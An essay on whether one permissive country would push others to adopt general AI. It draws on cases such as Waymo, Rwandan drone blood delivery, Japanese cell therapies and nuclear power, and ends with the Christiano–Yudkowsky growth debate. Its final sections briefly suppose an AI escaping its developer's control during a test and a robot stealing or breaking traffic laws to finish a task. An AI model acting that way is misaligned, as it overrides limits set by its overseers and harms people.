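Even a country that met all these conditions could not authorize people in other countries to use its products. Companies operating there can avoid other countries' laws on how or where to make a product, but their exports are still subject to the importing country's laws on whether people may use them.

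| What the permissive country offers | What can still stop it abroad |
|---|---|
| A new medicine | Approval by each buyer's drug regulator |
| Machinery and consumer goods | Tariffs and product safety standards |
| Ordinary software | Usually very little |
| Medical or legal advice online | Licensing laws, which are hard to enforce against a foreign chatbot |
| Houses, power lines and hospital care | All the usual local rules, because somebody has to provide them on the spot |

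Suppose Australia allowed AI to design medicines and test them in people with few restrictions. Australians might get the medicines years early. An American patient would still have to wait for the FDA, which can accept foreign trials but decides for itself whether they are good enough. The wait might be shorter, because thousands of Australians would already have taken the drug and doctors could see what happened to them. American patients who could afford it might also travel to Australia for treatment.

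Foreign competition should open factories and offices to AI well before hospitals and building sites. A customs officer checks whether a washing machine is safe, not whether an AI designed it. A German manufacturer would soon lose customers to cheaper Australian machines and would demand the right to use AI in its own factory. But a German hospital loses few patients to an Australian one, so its managers would feel far less pressure. Housing, energy, transport and health care would mostly be slow to open.

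Cheap imports could also make a ban easier to tolerate. German consumers would get the cheaper washing machines even if Germany banned AI in its own factories, though some of them would lose their jobs. The government could respond with tariffs instead of looser rules.

Forethought expects that a country with the best AI would still do much of its manufacturing abroad, because most of the world's workers and factories are elsewhere. An American AI might show German workers how to build robots with German machines. German workplace rules would then apply, and Germany could tax the output. A permissive country with excellent AI but few factories would need other countries' permission to get the full benefit.

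A large market's rules can also affect products sold elsewhere. Companies often follow EU rules everywhere because making one version of a product is cheaper than making two, a pattern the law professor Anu Bradford calls the Brussels effect. For example, Apple moved iPhones worldwide to the USB-C socket after the EU required it. The EU's AI Act also covers some foreign companies directly, if people in the EU use what their systems produce.

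The Brussels effect is probably weaker for AI services than for phones, because a company can switch off a feature in one region without building anything new. Apple launched its AI features in the United States in October 2024 but did not bring them to iPhones in the EU until the following spring. So strict European rules don't necessarily stop an Australian company from offering more features at home. The rules matter most to companies that cannot survive without European customers, which could include nearly every AI company in a small permissive country.

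### Does the argument prove too much?

Another participant in the 2021 discussion objected that if competition forced regulators to give way, no industry would be overregulated. The objector claimed that nuclear power could be far cheaper under sensible rules, yet no country had made it so. The defender of the argument answered that nuclear power had never offered a gain that large.

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, lists many more technologies that seem valuable but that countries have slowed over safety or ethics, often without any treaty. They include genetically modified food, geoengineering and the genetic modification of humans. She notes that the FDA banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infections killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Any other country could have pressed ahead, but none brought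 a vaccine to market. Penicillin was slow to develop even without a ban. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but no one seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. Grace concludes that economic forces are weaker than people assume.

Barnett and colleagues reply that restraint works when a technology has good substitutes or pays off slowly. People without nuclear power can burn gas, and a country that cloned its most talented citizens would wait decades for any advantage. They think governments fail to restrain a technology that offers quick and overwhelming gains. In the 1990s, for example, the United States tried to restrict strong encryption, but the effort collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet.

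This reply deals with most of Grace's list. A strep A vaccine would have saved many lives, but it would not have made one country richer or stronger than its neighbours. However, the reply makes the theory hard to test, because its defenders can explain any successful ban by deciding afterwards that the technology wasn't valuable enough. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that few past technologies could have raised output tenfold, so there is little history to learn from. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) goes further, describing prominent debates about AI's future as philosophical disagreements about how technology changes, more than disputes over facts.

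AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that governments can stop innovation in a field much more easily than they can stop an existing technology from spreading. Inventing something usually takes a rare combination of educated people, capital and the rule of law, and countries that ignore international norms seldom have it. Copying is easier, because the designs already exist and everyone can see the benefits. Most of Grace's examples are of research that was never finished. But a general AI would already exist by the time anyone was deciding whether to let it practise medicine, so her examples are better evidence about whether countries could avoid building it than about whether they could avoid using it.

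Drago takes a middle position in *Technocalvinism*, a reply to Mechanize. He rejects the idea that people have no control over technology and argues that they can still develop some kinds before others. If so, competition might force countries to accept AI without determining which uses they accept first.

### What regulators gain and whom they copy

The objector in 2021 also pointed out that economic incentives act on the companies, not on the people who regulate them. A drug reviewer doesn't get a bonus when the economy grows. A reader of Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson's blog, similarly asked what stops regulators from being too strict, since they face public anger after a disaster if they are too lax.

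Competition between countries might push slow regulators to move faster. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* argues that governments compete for investment, trade and productive workers, which gives them some reason to adopt better economic policies. Cato is a libertarian think tank and generally welcomes such pressure. But the pressure reaches regulators only indirectly. Companies must first leave or threaten to leave, then a finance minister must notice the lost taxes, and then legislators must overrule or reform the agency. This works best for businesses that can move, such as a robotics company that can take its laboratory to Australia, and less well for hospitals, which can't take their patients with them.

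Hanson doubts that countries compete much on regulation. In *The World Forager Elite*, written for Overcoming Bias during the Covid pandemic, he describes a "strong world culture of regulators", shaped by elites who talk to one another and want one another's approval. Early in 2020, public health authorities planned to treat the virus like earlier ones. Elites changed their minds, and within weeks most of the world had adopted lockdowns and masks. He complains that countries everywhere rejected alternatives such as challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine faster, and cheap but less reliable tests.

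Later events weakened his example. In 2021, many governments handed out cheap rapid tests, and British researchers deliberately infected a few dozen volunteers. Sweden had avoided a strict lockdown from the start. But the British trial began after vaccines were already in use, so no country ran such a trial when it would have saved the most time.

Regulators in different countries can adopt similar rules without a treaty or a fashion among elites. A group of experts with no legal authority recommends international limits on radiation exposure, and countries follow its recommendations because they trust its judgement. Something similar could happen with medical AI if doctors' and regulators' associations agreed on common standards. Foreign regulators might then reject evidence from a small country that ignored those standards.

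The habit of copying could also speed up approval. If Britain's drug regulator let an AI prescribe and the results were good, agencies that usually follow it would have a respectable precedent and would face less blame for any failure. A successful trial in a country with a reputation for loose rules would carry less weight. Whether a use of AI spreads to other countries may therefore depend as much on the permissive country's standing with foreign regulators as on its growth rate.

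### Races to deregulate

Competition could also push governments to remove rules that protect people. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes a widespread belief that countries must give up safety rules to win an AI race, usually between the United States and China. Each government fears that the other will get ahead, so both remove safeguards and end up less safe. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, thinks the belief rests on mistakes about how long a lead lasts, how much rules slow companies down and whether deregulation makes a country more secure.

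Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems shrank from 9 per cent to 2 per cent in thirteen months. A country that gives up its rules to build better models may therefore gain a lead of only a few months. A lead in using AI could last longer, because two countries could have almost identical models while only one allowed them to run mines.

The evidence that rules don't slow companies is mixed. Abiri cites a study in which financial start-ups raised 15 per cent more money after entering a regulatory sandbox, a scheme that lets companies test products under supervision, often with some rules relaxed. This suggests that clear permission attracts investors, but it is poor evidence for strict rules in general, because a sandbox usually makes starting easier. A permissive country might do best with a similar scheme that combines quick approval, clear conditions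 and close monitoring, so that one scandal doesn't end the experiment.

Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, expects governments to face a trade-off. If their rules differ, companies can move to wherever the rules are loosest, but companies that sell in many countries must follow many sets of rules. Countries with similar interests may respond by forming clubs with common rules. But Lancieri thinks governments may drift towards isolation because so much is at stake. Clubs would make it harder for one permissive country to move fast alone, since losing access to a club could mean losing many customers. But a club of permissive countries would have a much larger market than a single country and could supply more of its own needs.

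### Who controls the models

The Australian example assumed that any country could obtain advanced AI. In 2021, the participant expected that most countries could buy as much of the necessary hardware as they wanted. By 2026 that looked doubtful, because the United States restricted exports of advanced chips and American companies owned most of the leading models.

Leicht's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* describes how Washington had begun to use this control. In April 2026, Anthropic gave early access to its Mythos model to a few organisations, all in the United States. When the company wanted to include more, the government objected, citing security and a shortage of computing power. By Leicht's account, an executive order later gave the government exclusive access to frontier models for up to 30 days before release. Leicht also reports that officials used export control powers in a dispute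 with Anthropic, which cut off global access to another model, Claude Fable 5.

Australia could legalise every use of AI and still need the United States' permission to use American systems. A two-month delay in getting access would hardly matter to a country that expected to spend years building mines, but the threat of losing access altogether would matter a great deal. Anyone investing in an Australian factory run by an American AI would have to consider what would happen if the US government cut off access.

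A country that has downloaded an open model can keep running it whatever its developer or a foreign government decides. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have released open models, but Leicht thinks that Chinese firms are abandoning the practice and that followers will fall behind as computing gets more expensive. If an open model ever reached the level of a general AI, a permissive country could start with it even if better models existed, but it would still need chips, which the United States could restrict.

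Leicht also suggests that countries that stay out, closing their markets to foreign AI, might still grow richer by today's standards while becoming less and less important to everyone else. He compares them to an eighteenth-century society that sat out the Industrial Revolution and felt comfortable until steamships arrived. A government might accept that trade-off for a long time, particularly if its voters disliked what they saw abroad. The prospect of falling behind would then put little pressure on it to relax its rules.

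The United States and China have the best supply of models and chips and are best able to resist foreign pressure. The United States already produces a quarter of world output, so it would need only about five years of 30 per cent growth to match the rest of the world combined. But it also has the drug trials, environmental reviews and licensing boards that a permissive country was supposed to avoid. A smaller country is more likely to go first with a single use, such as AI prescriptions or driverless lorries, running on a model that the American or Chinese government has allowed it to have.

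## What happened when one place gave permission first?

Governments have often allowed a technology that others forbade or delayed, so past cases partly test the idea that one permissive country would force the rest to follow. To compare them, it helps to ask what the government allowed and when, how fast use grew, whether other places followed, and what went wrong. Of these cases, driverless taxis have the best data and are the closest to general AI.

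### Driverless taxis in Arizona and California

In 2004 the US military's research agency offered $1 million to anyone whose driverless car could cross 142 miles of desert. The best car drove about seven miles. Google started a driverless car project in 2009, and the industry then needed public roads for testing.

Arizona allowed self-driving cars early. In August 2015 its governor, Doug Ducey, ordered state agencies to support testing. When Uber put self-driving cars on the streets of San Francisco the following year without a Californian permit, California cancelled their registrations, and Uber moved them to Arizona. In March 2018 Ducey explicitly allowed cars with nobody inside. Later that month an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, while the safety driver was watching a video. Ducey suspended Uber's tests but let other companies carry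 on. Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car project, opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020.

California grants permission in stages. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) first lets a company test with a driver, then test without one, and then run a service. A second agency, the Public Utilities Commission, decides whether the company may carry passengers and charge them. In August 2023 the commission let Waymo and Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour.

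Cruise kept that freedom for less than eleven weeks. On 2 October a human driver hit a woman, knocking her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but still hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It said Cruise had at first shown officials the collision but not the dragging; Cruise disputed this. Cruise stopped running its driverless cars across the country. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, gave up on robotaxis in December 2024.

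Waymo kept its permits and grew quickly. The table combines figures from eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* and Liberal.gr's *Waymo* with the company's latest statement, which appears in Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026).

| Date | Waymo rides a week |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | 10,000 |
| May 2024 | 50,000 |
| April 2025 | 250,000 |
| March 2026 | 500,000 |
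| November 2026 | Over 500,000 |

Rides grew fivefold in each of the first two years and doubled in the third, but seem to have risen little since March 2026. Waymo's fleet kept growing, from about 3,000 cars in late 2025 to 4,488 (Rivers 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*) a year later. The company reportedly wanted 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). With a month left in 2026, it had just over half of the 8,000.

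A shortage of permits probably doesn't explain the slower growth. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found that Waymo's cars drove 18 per cent more miles in California in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but gave 3 per cent fewer rides. The cars drove nearly half of the miles without a passenger. A pause in freeway service accounts for some of this, and Waymo may also have added cars faster than it gained customers. The whole business is still small, giving about as many rides in a week as Uber gives worldwide in half an hour.

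Arizona's rules came earlier and were looser than California's, but once California opened, the size of its market mattered more, and Waymo's service there outgrew the one in Arizona. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg estimates that Waymo had more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco and 900 in Los Angeles, but a little over 500 in Phoenix. By Hubbard's figures, California had about 357,000 rides a week in September 2026, which could be as much as 70 per cent of Waymo's total.

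### Floods, roadworks and a freeway ban

Most of Waymo's own trouble came from unusual conditions. In spring 2026, after a car drove into a flooded road, Waymo recalled its fleet, which meant updating the software. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled the fleet again in June, after at least 13 cases of cars entering closed freeways. It had already stopped freeway rides in May, and it restarted them at the end of July.

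The fix did not work well enough. On 5 November three Waymos drove into a closed section of Route 101 south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to get past police cars that were holding back traffic. The DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard" and barred them from the state's freeways unless a human driver was on board. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that the company then stopped freeway rides in every other state.

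The order did not affect Waymo's service on ordinary streets. According to Freedom Bunker, the DMV had adopted rules in April 2026 that let it restrict part of a driverless fleet's operations. In 2023 it had taken all of Cruise's driverless cars off the road. Regulators who can suspend only a company's freeway service, rather than all of it, may be more willing to grant permission, because correcting a mistake does less damage to the company and its passengers.

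### Are the cars safer than people?

The most useful independent evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund. Until a rule change in 2025, companies had to report even trivial scrapes involving driverless cars to the federal government, whereas people often leave real crashes unreported, so the raw numbers for earlier years can't be compared with those for human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) uses the reports from 2021 to 2024 but counts only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these over about 50 million miles. At the rate for human drivers in the same places, there would have been about 200.

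The 68 per cent difference varied by city. Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 per cent higher, but the sample there was small. The researchers could not calculate rates for other companies, which do not publish their mileage. The data stop in 2024, so they exclude the public freeway service that began in November 2025.

Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers, using police records from the counties where it operates and giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) reports that, in that comparison, Waymo's cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries up to June 2026 than human drivers would have had, and 95 per cent fewer with serious injuries or deaths. The 82 per cent figure includes an adjustment for unreported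 injuries. Without it, the reduction would be closer to three quarters.

Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the average human drives an older car and is sometimes distracted, so some of the gap in accidents may come from automatic emergency braking, which ordinary new cars also have. This objection matters for deciding whether to subsidise robotaxis or better brakes, but less for deciding whether to allow robotaxis, because they share the road with actual drivers, including distracted ones and those in older cars.

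Nobody can yet say much about deaths, because they are too rare. Americans die on the roads at a little over one per 100 million miles driven, so only about three deaths would be expected even in 271 million miles. Waymo's comparison also leaves out freeways, where speeds are highest and where the DMV has found the cars dangerous.

Crash counts can mislead in the other direction. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) notes that Waymo was involved in 536 of the 572 driverless car crashes reported in California by mid-November, but Waymo also runs by far the largest fleet. Hubbard counted any contact as a collision and found that Waymo had six per million miles in the third quarter, the lowest rate in seven quarters.

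### Trust before and after the cars arrive

In San Francisco, where a driverless taxi service is running, support for the taxis among the city's voters rose from 44 per cent in September 2023 to 67 per cent in July 2025, according to GrowSF, a local political group that favours the cars. National opinion changed much less. The motoring association AAA found that the share of American drivers who were afraid of riding in a self-driving car fell from 68 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in 2025, when 13 per cent said they would trust one.

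The two surveys asked different questions, and Cruise left San Francisco between them. Still, a rise of 23 points in under two years suggests that a visible local service can win people over faster than news coverage can. In surveys about AI in general, by contrast, opinion has not improved even as use has grown. Robotaxis may be easier to judge than chatbots, since residents can watch hundreds of the cars stop at the same crossing.

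### Chinese cities and American refusals

The Chinese company Baidu began charging for driverless rides in Wuhan and Chongqing in 2022. By October 2025 it said its Apollo Go service was giving 250,000 fully driverless rides a week, about as many as Waymo had given that spring. Wuhan's taxi drivers feared for their jobs, and after protests, regulators stopped issuing new permits for several months from late 2024.

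On 31 March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in traffic in Wuhan at once, stranding passengers, though police reported no injuries. The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* relays a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that the government then stopped issuing licences nationwide, so no company could add cars or enter a new city. San Vicente (2026), in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*, reports that permits resumed in July. That same month, Baidu brought its cars to London for road tests, according to TechNode's *China's Robotaxi enters London for first time* (2026). A central government can open many cities quickly, but one company's fault can then delay all its competitors nationwide.

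New York is still closed to driverless services because state law requires a licensed driver to keep a hand on the wheel. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing robotaxis outside New York City, but withdrew the plan in February 2026 because the legislature would not support it, as Newsmax's *New York Gov. Hochul Pulls Plug on Robotaxi Expansion* (2026) reports. Drivers' unions had argued that the plan would eliminate jobs. In Massachusetts, the governor dropped a similar provision after a union representing 70,000 gig workers objected, according to Wilkins (2026), *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*.

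Better safety figures would do little to persuade these opponents, because a safer robotaxi would threaten more jobs. The states that refuse robotaxis have also suffered no obvious disadvantage so far, because a New York taxi driver does not compete with a car in Phoenix. Even in San Francisco, where robotaxis do compete with human drivers, a 2025 comparison by the price-tracking company Obi found that Waymo charged more on average than Uber or Lyft.

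### Technology or permission?

Sixteen years passed between the desert race and Waymo's public service in Phoenix, and nearly all of that delay was technical. Arizona had encouraged testing since 2015 and no law prevented the service, yet Waymo took another five years to let the public ride without a driver, in a suburban area that was fairly easy to drive in.

Freeways offer an even clearer comparison. Baron reports in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that Waymo had wanted to drive on them since 2009. It began carrying passengers on freeways in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco area on the same day in November 2025. If California's stricter rules had been the main obstacle, Phoenix should have had freeway rides much earlier.

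Waiting for permission did delay robotaxis somewhat in California. CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025) reports that the DMV approved a much larger service area in November 2025, including San Diego. The Public Utilities Commission approved it almost nine months later, in August 2026. But Waymo had planned to open in San Diego in mid-2026 and opened on 1 September, so the second approval probably delayed passengers there by only a month or two. Together with the wait for paid rides in San Francisco in 2023, permission may have delayed service in California by about a year in total.

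In New York, most of Waymo's delay now comes from waiting for permission, and the wait is getting longer. Snow and dense traffic might have kept the company out for a while anyway, but the law prevents it from finding out whether they would have.

Dates alone probably understate the effect of regulation. Companies also held back because they knew they could lose their permission after one serious accident, as Uber and Cruise did, and from the outside this caution looks like slow engineering. Even so, technology seems to account for about 14 of the 16 years before the Phoenix launch. A general AI might have shortened those years a great deal, but it would not have removed New York's requirement that a driver keep a hand on the wheel.

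### Blood by drone in Rwanda

In October 2016 Rwanda let the American company Zipline deliver blood to hospitals with small autonomous drones that drop packages by parachute. The government was both the regulator and the customer. It wanted the service because blood spoils and many hospitals were hours by road from the central blood stores.

In a study published in *The Lancet Global Health*, Marie Paul Nisingizwe and colleagues examined almost 13,000 blood orders from 2017 to 2019. The average delivery took about 50 minutes, at least 79 minutes less than their estimate for the same journey by road. After a year, hospitals were throwing away 67 per cent less expired blood. The study did not test whether more patients survived, but hospitals could easily see the improvement.

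Ghana followed in 2019, then Nigeria, Kenya and Ivory Coast. In Ghana, the medical association and opposition politicians complained that the money should go to ambulances and basic clinics first. Their objection was about priorities more than safety, and it delayed the service only briefly. Zipline passed one million deliveries worldwide in April 2024.

The United States took longer to give permission. Zipline began delivering for Walmart in Arkansas in 2021, but until September 2023 the aviation regulator required people to watch the sky along the route. American airspace is much busier than Rwanda's, and waiting led to fewer deaths because most American hospitals can get blood by road. But the company could point to seven years of safe flights in Africa, and it could bring the same aircraft and procedures to the United States.

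### Japan's conditional cell therapies

Since November 2014, Japan has been able to give a cell or gene therapy temporary approval, lasting up to seven years, once small trials suggest that it is safe and likely to work. The company can sell the treatment while it collects the evidence for full approval, and public insurance pays most of the cost. Japan wanted to bring treatments to patients sooner and attract the industry.

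One of the first was HeartSheet, a patch of the patient's own muscle cells for severe heart failure. Japan approved it in 2015 after a trial with seven patients. Nine years later, government advisers concluded that the company had not shown that the patch worked, and it left the market. Collategene, a gene therapy for poor circulation in the legs, received conditional approval in 2019 and left the market in 2024, also without being shown to work. Japan approved Stemirac, a treatment for spinal injuries, in 2018 on evidence from 13 patients and no control group, and scientists abroad strongly criticized the decision.

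The withdrawals could mean the system worked, since it caught products that failed. But this took years, and meanwhile patients received treatments of uncertain value at public expense. Conditional approval also makes the missing evidence harder to collect, because few patients will risk getting a placebo in a trial when they can get the real product from a hospital.

Other governments copied Japan before any of this was known. South Korea passed a law on regenerative medicine in 2019, and Taiwan's 2024 law allows conditional approvals for up to five years. In the United States, supporters of a 2016 bill pointed to Japan's example, but Congress settled for closer FDA guidance and faster review. Japan still uses the approach. In February 2026 an official panel backed conditional approval of two treatments made from reprogrammed cells, one for Parkinson's disease and one for heart failure,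 each after a trial with fewer than ten patients.

A permissive rule can therefore spread without a successful product. Regulators elsewhere followed because a respected country was trying something new and the industry might move there.

### Nuclear power in four countries

Nuclear power is the usual example of a technology that regulation made expensive, and it is a good test of whether countries copy others that build more cheaply, because costs differ so much between them. The figures below are rough, because the American cost includes interest during construction, the French one does not, and Chinese costs are hard for outsiders to check.

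| Country | Recent project | Construction time | Cost per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Vogtle 3 and 4 | 10 years each | About $15,000 |
| France | Flamanville 3 | 17 years | About €8,000 |
| South Korea | Shin Hanul 1, with the budget for 3 and 4 | 10 years | About $3,000 |
| China | Fuqing 5, with typical recent costs | Under 6 years | $2,500 to $3,000 |

France had once built reactors quickly. After the oil shock of 1973, a single state-owned utility ordered dozens of reactors to a few standard designs, and by 1990 they supplied about three quarters of the country's electricity. Then France almost stopped building, and by the time it started a new reactor at Flamanville in 2007, many of the experienced welders and engineers had retired. South Korea kept building, and Jessica Lovering and colleagues found in 2016 that its costs had fallen over several decades while American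 costs rose sharply. Critics replied that the Korean figures came from the industry. In 2012 and 2013, investigators discovered that suppliers had forged safety certificates for parts, and several Korean reactors had to shut down.

Rules that changed during construction added to American costs, especially after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, but they were not the only cause. In 2020 Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues traced more than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987 to indirect costs such as engineering and supervision. They also found that workers on site had become much less productive than planners assumed, partly because of time spent meeting safety rules and partly because of poor management.

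Cheap reactors in one country did not force others to change. Italy closed its nuclear plants after a referendum in 1987 but has bought electricity from France ever since, so it still uses some nuclear power without running reactors. A successful reactor programme is also difficult to copy. Even if a country adopted Korea's rules quickly, it would need many years to train a workforce like Korea's.

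### Infecting volunteers with Covid

In March 2020 three researchers proposed running challenge trials of Covid vaccines on young, healthy volunteers. Tens of thousands of people offered to take part. No government allowed such a trial that year, and British researchers did not infect their first volunteer until March 2021.

The British trial went well. Of the 34 volunteers included in the results, 18 became infected and none fell seriously ill. Researchers had to establish a suitable dose before they could test any vaccine, so an earlier start would not have shown within weeks whether a vaccine worked. Because the virus was spreading so fast, ordinary trials gave results by November 2020. A challenge trial might have saved a month or two, or possibly no time at all. It could save much more in the next pandemic if the disease spreads more slowly.

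Nobody went first because the whole world would have gained if a trial had produced a vaccine sooner, but the one government that approved the trial would have been blamed if a volunteer had died. A second British study later tried to reinfect people who had recovered from Covid and could not cause a lasting infection even at high doses. This difficulty made such trials less useful once most people were immune.

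### Who is offering to go first now?

Several places want to be the permissive home for AI or experimental medicine. Their announcements are easier to find than their results.

| Place | Permission or plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi | Taxis with no staff on board | The Chinese company WeRide and Uber began paid rides in November 2025 |
| United Arab Emirates | AI to help write laws, which officials expected to cut the time by up to 70 per cent | The 70 per cent is a forecast; no independent measurement by early 2026 |
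| Próspera, a special zone in Honduras | Its own medical rules, under which a company sold an experimental gene therapy | No large controlled trial by early 2026 |
| Montana | Clinics may sell treatments that have passed only Phase I | No published patient results by early 2026 |

Texas also opened a scheme in January 2026 that lets companies test AI systems for up to three years with some state rules relaxed. Utah's trial of AI prescriptions is unusual because it has published figures, which have been mixed.

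Próspera shows how fragile a zone's permission can be. It attracted investors partly by promising that its laws would stay the same for decades. Honduras repealed the law behind the zone in 2022, and the country's Supreme Court ruled such zones unconstitutional in 2024. Próspera kept operating and demanded almost $11 billion in compensation. Montana has a different weakness, because it can change its own law but the FDA still controls whether a company may ship an unapproved drug across state lines.

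Abu Dhabi's driverless taxis have made the most progress because the technology already worked elsewhere. A Gulf state with one decision-maker, wide modern roads and no powerful drivers' union could approve it quickly. Those advantages would not help a clinic in Montana learn whether its gene therapy works, and the patients who pay for it are unlikely to find out either unless somebody runs a proper trial.

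### Why some permissions spread

Driverless taxis and blood drones spread because one company could take the same machine and its safety record to the next regulator. A reactor, by contrast, has to be built again by local workers under local rules. Cell therapies are fairly easy to take to other countries, but Japan's system produced too little evidence to persuade stricter regulators that the products worked.

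It also helped when the place that took the risk received the benefit itself, and soon. Rwandan doctors had blood within the hour. The benefits of a challenge trial would have been enormous but spread across the world, and no health minister could have identified the citizens it had saved.

No reluctant government in these cases gave in because it was falling behind. Those that followed mostly did so because they liked what they saw or because a company asked. This is limited evidence against the strong version of the theory, since neither taxis nor reactors multiply a country's output. A general AI could put far more pressure on the countries that refused it.

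The cases are also a biased sample, because people remember successful pioneers more easily than failed ones. Nevada passed the first American law on driverless cars in 2011, four years before Arizona's order, but Waymo didn't open in Las Vegas until 2026. Singapore hosted the world's first public robotaxi trial in 2016 but still had no large service a decade later. Few people who cite Rwanda mention Switzerland, where the postal service began flying laboratory samples between hospitals by drone in 2017, only months after Rwanda's first deliveries. Two of the Swiss drones crashed in 2019, one of them near a group of small children, and the postal service later gave up the business.

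## Does slow adoption also slow the dangers?

Driverless cars and cell therapies needed permission to reach the public, and regulators could withdraw it when something went wrong. So slow approval might protect people as well as delay benefits. How much it protects them depends on where the danger arises. A badly tested AI surgeon can hurt patients only once a hospital uses it. But an AI that helps a criminal break into a bank, or that escapes its developer's control during a test, can do harm before any regulator knows about it.

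### What needs no permission

Approval rules mostly cover medicine, building, transport and the licensed professions. A software company doesn't need approval to let AI write its programs, unless the product is something like a medical device. AI companies can use their newest models for their own research without any agency's approval. Criminals ignore approval rules. Armies have internal rules, and the US Defense Department requires senior officials to approve some autonomous weapons, but those officials work for the department that wants the weapons. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes.

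AI has spread very quickly where nobody has to permit it. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic in June 2026, reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to its software in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. That change took about 15 months, compared with 27 months for an average Phase I drug trial. In September Anthropic reported that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

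Anthropic, which sells Claude, reported these figures and used its own models to judge which work Claude had led. The share of code is also a poor measure of the share of work, since people may still decide what to build and whether the result is any good. In a small independent test by Kirgis and colleagues, published in July 2026, AI agents did all the engineering for two unpublished research projects, but the projects' original authors rejected both results.

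Software has bottlenecks too. In September, MIT Sloan reported a finding by Demirer, Musolff and Yang that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads.

### Would the economy give a warning?

In September 2021 two AI safety researchers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, argued online about whether AI would visibly transform the economy before it became dangerous. Christiano expected that it would, and predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. That means at least four years of growth averaging 19 per cent a year, which would be easy to notice.

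He reasoned that companies build and sell weaker versions of a valuable technology first. If one system could improve itself enormously in a day, an earlier one could probably have done so in a month, and somebody would already have made a lot of money from the earlier one.

Yudkowsky expected economic growth to stay at around 5 per cent a year until AI suddenly killed everyone. He thought weaker systems would come first, but regulation would keep most of their benefits out of the economy. He said a vaccine takes a day to design but years to get permission to sell, and he thought the same was true of aircraft, medical technology and houses. In his view, the company that built the fatal system might also be able to make a true self-driving car, but regulatory approval would still be a few years away when everyone died.

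If Yudkowsky is right, ordinary economic growth is no evidence that AI is safe. Slow institutions would limit AI's effects on daily life, so anyone who judged its progress by those effects would underestimate it.

Christiano replied that factories, robots, solar panels, chips and mining equipment left plenty of room for growth. Some places might refuse to build them, but he thought it unlikely that the whole world would. He also said his forecast would fail if progress jumped, which could happen if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or were unable to, and then changed their minds.

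Christiano estimated in 2021 that the world spent about $10 billion a year on AI research and development, and expected it to spend far more before AI became dangerous. Later evidence supports that expectation. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending that year, much of it for AI. AI has also improved fairly steadily by some measures. Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

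Yudkowsky was closer on where AI would have an effect. He said that if he had to bet on a sudden jump in income, he would choose a lightly regulated product such as a coding assistant. Coding has changed quickly, while forecasters still expect US growth of only about 2.5 per cent. Some AI abilities have also improved abruptly. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve, the best score rose from 0.5 per cent in March 2026 to 62.7 per cent in September, using the ARC Prize Foundation's standard set-up.

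The disagreement between Christiano and Yudkowsky is unresolved, because Christiano's forecast is about the last years before AI becomes dangerous, and nobody knows whether those years have begun. Modest growth in 2026 fits Yudkowsky's view, but it would also fit with dangerous AI still being decades away.

### The case that danger comes with use

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's benefits and risks arise mainly when people deploy it, so slow adoption gives society time to notice problems and several chances to stop them. A company will want to see an AI do well at less important decisions before letting it make important ones. Their example is a robot told to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it stole them or ignored traffic laws, its owner would switch it off long before putting it in charge of anything bigger.

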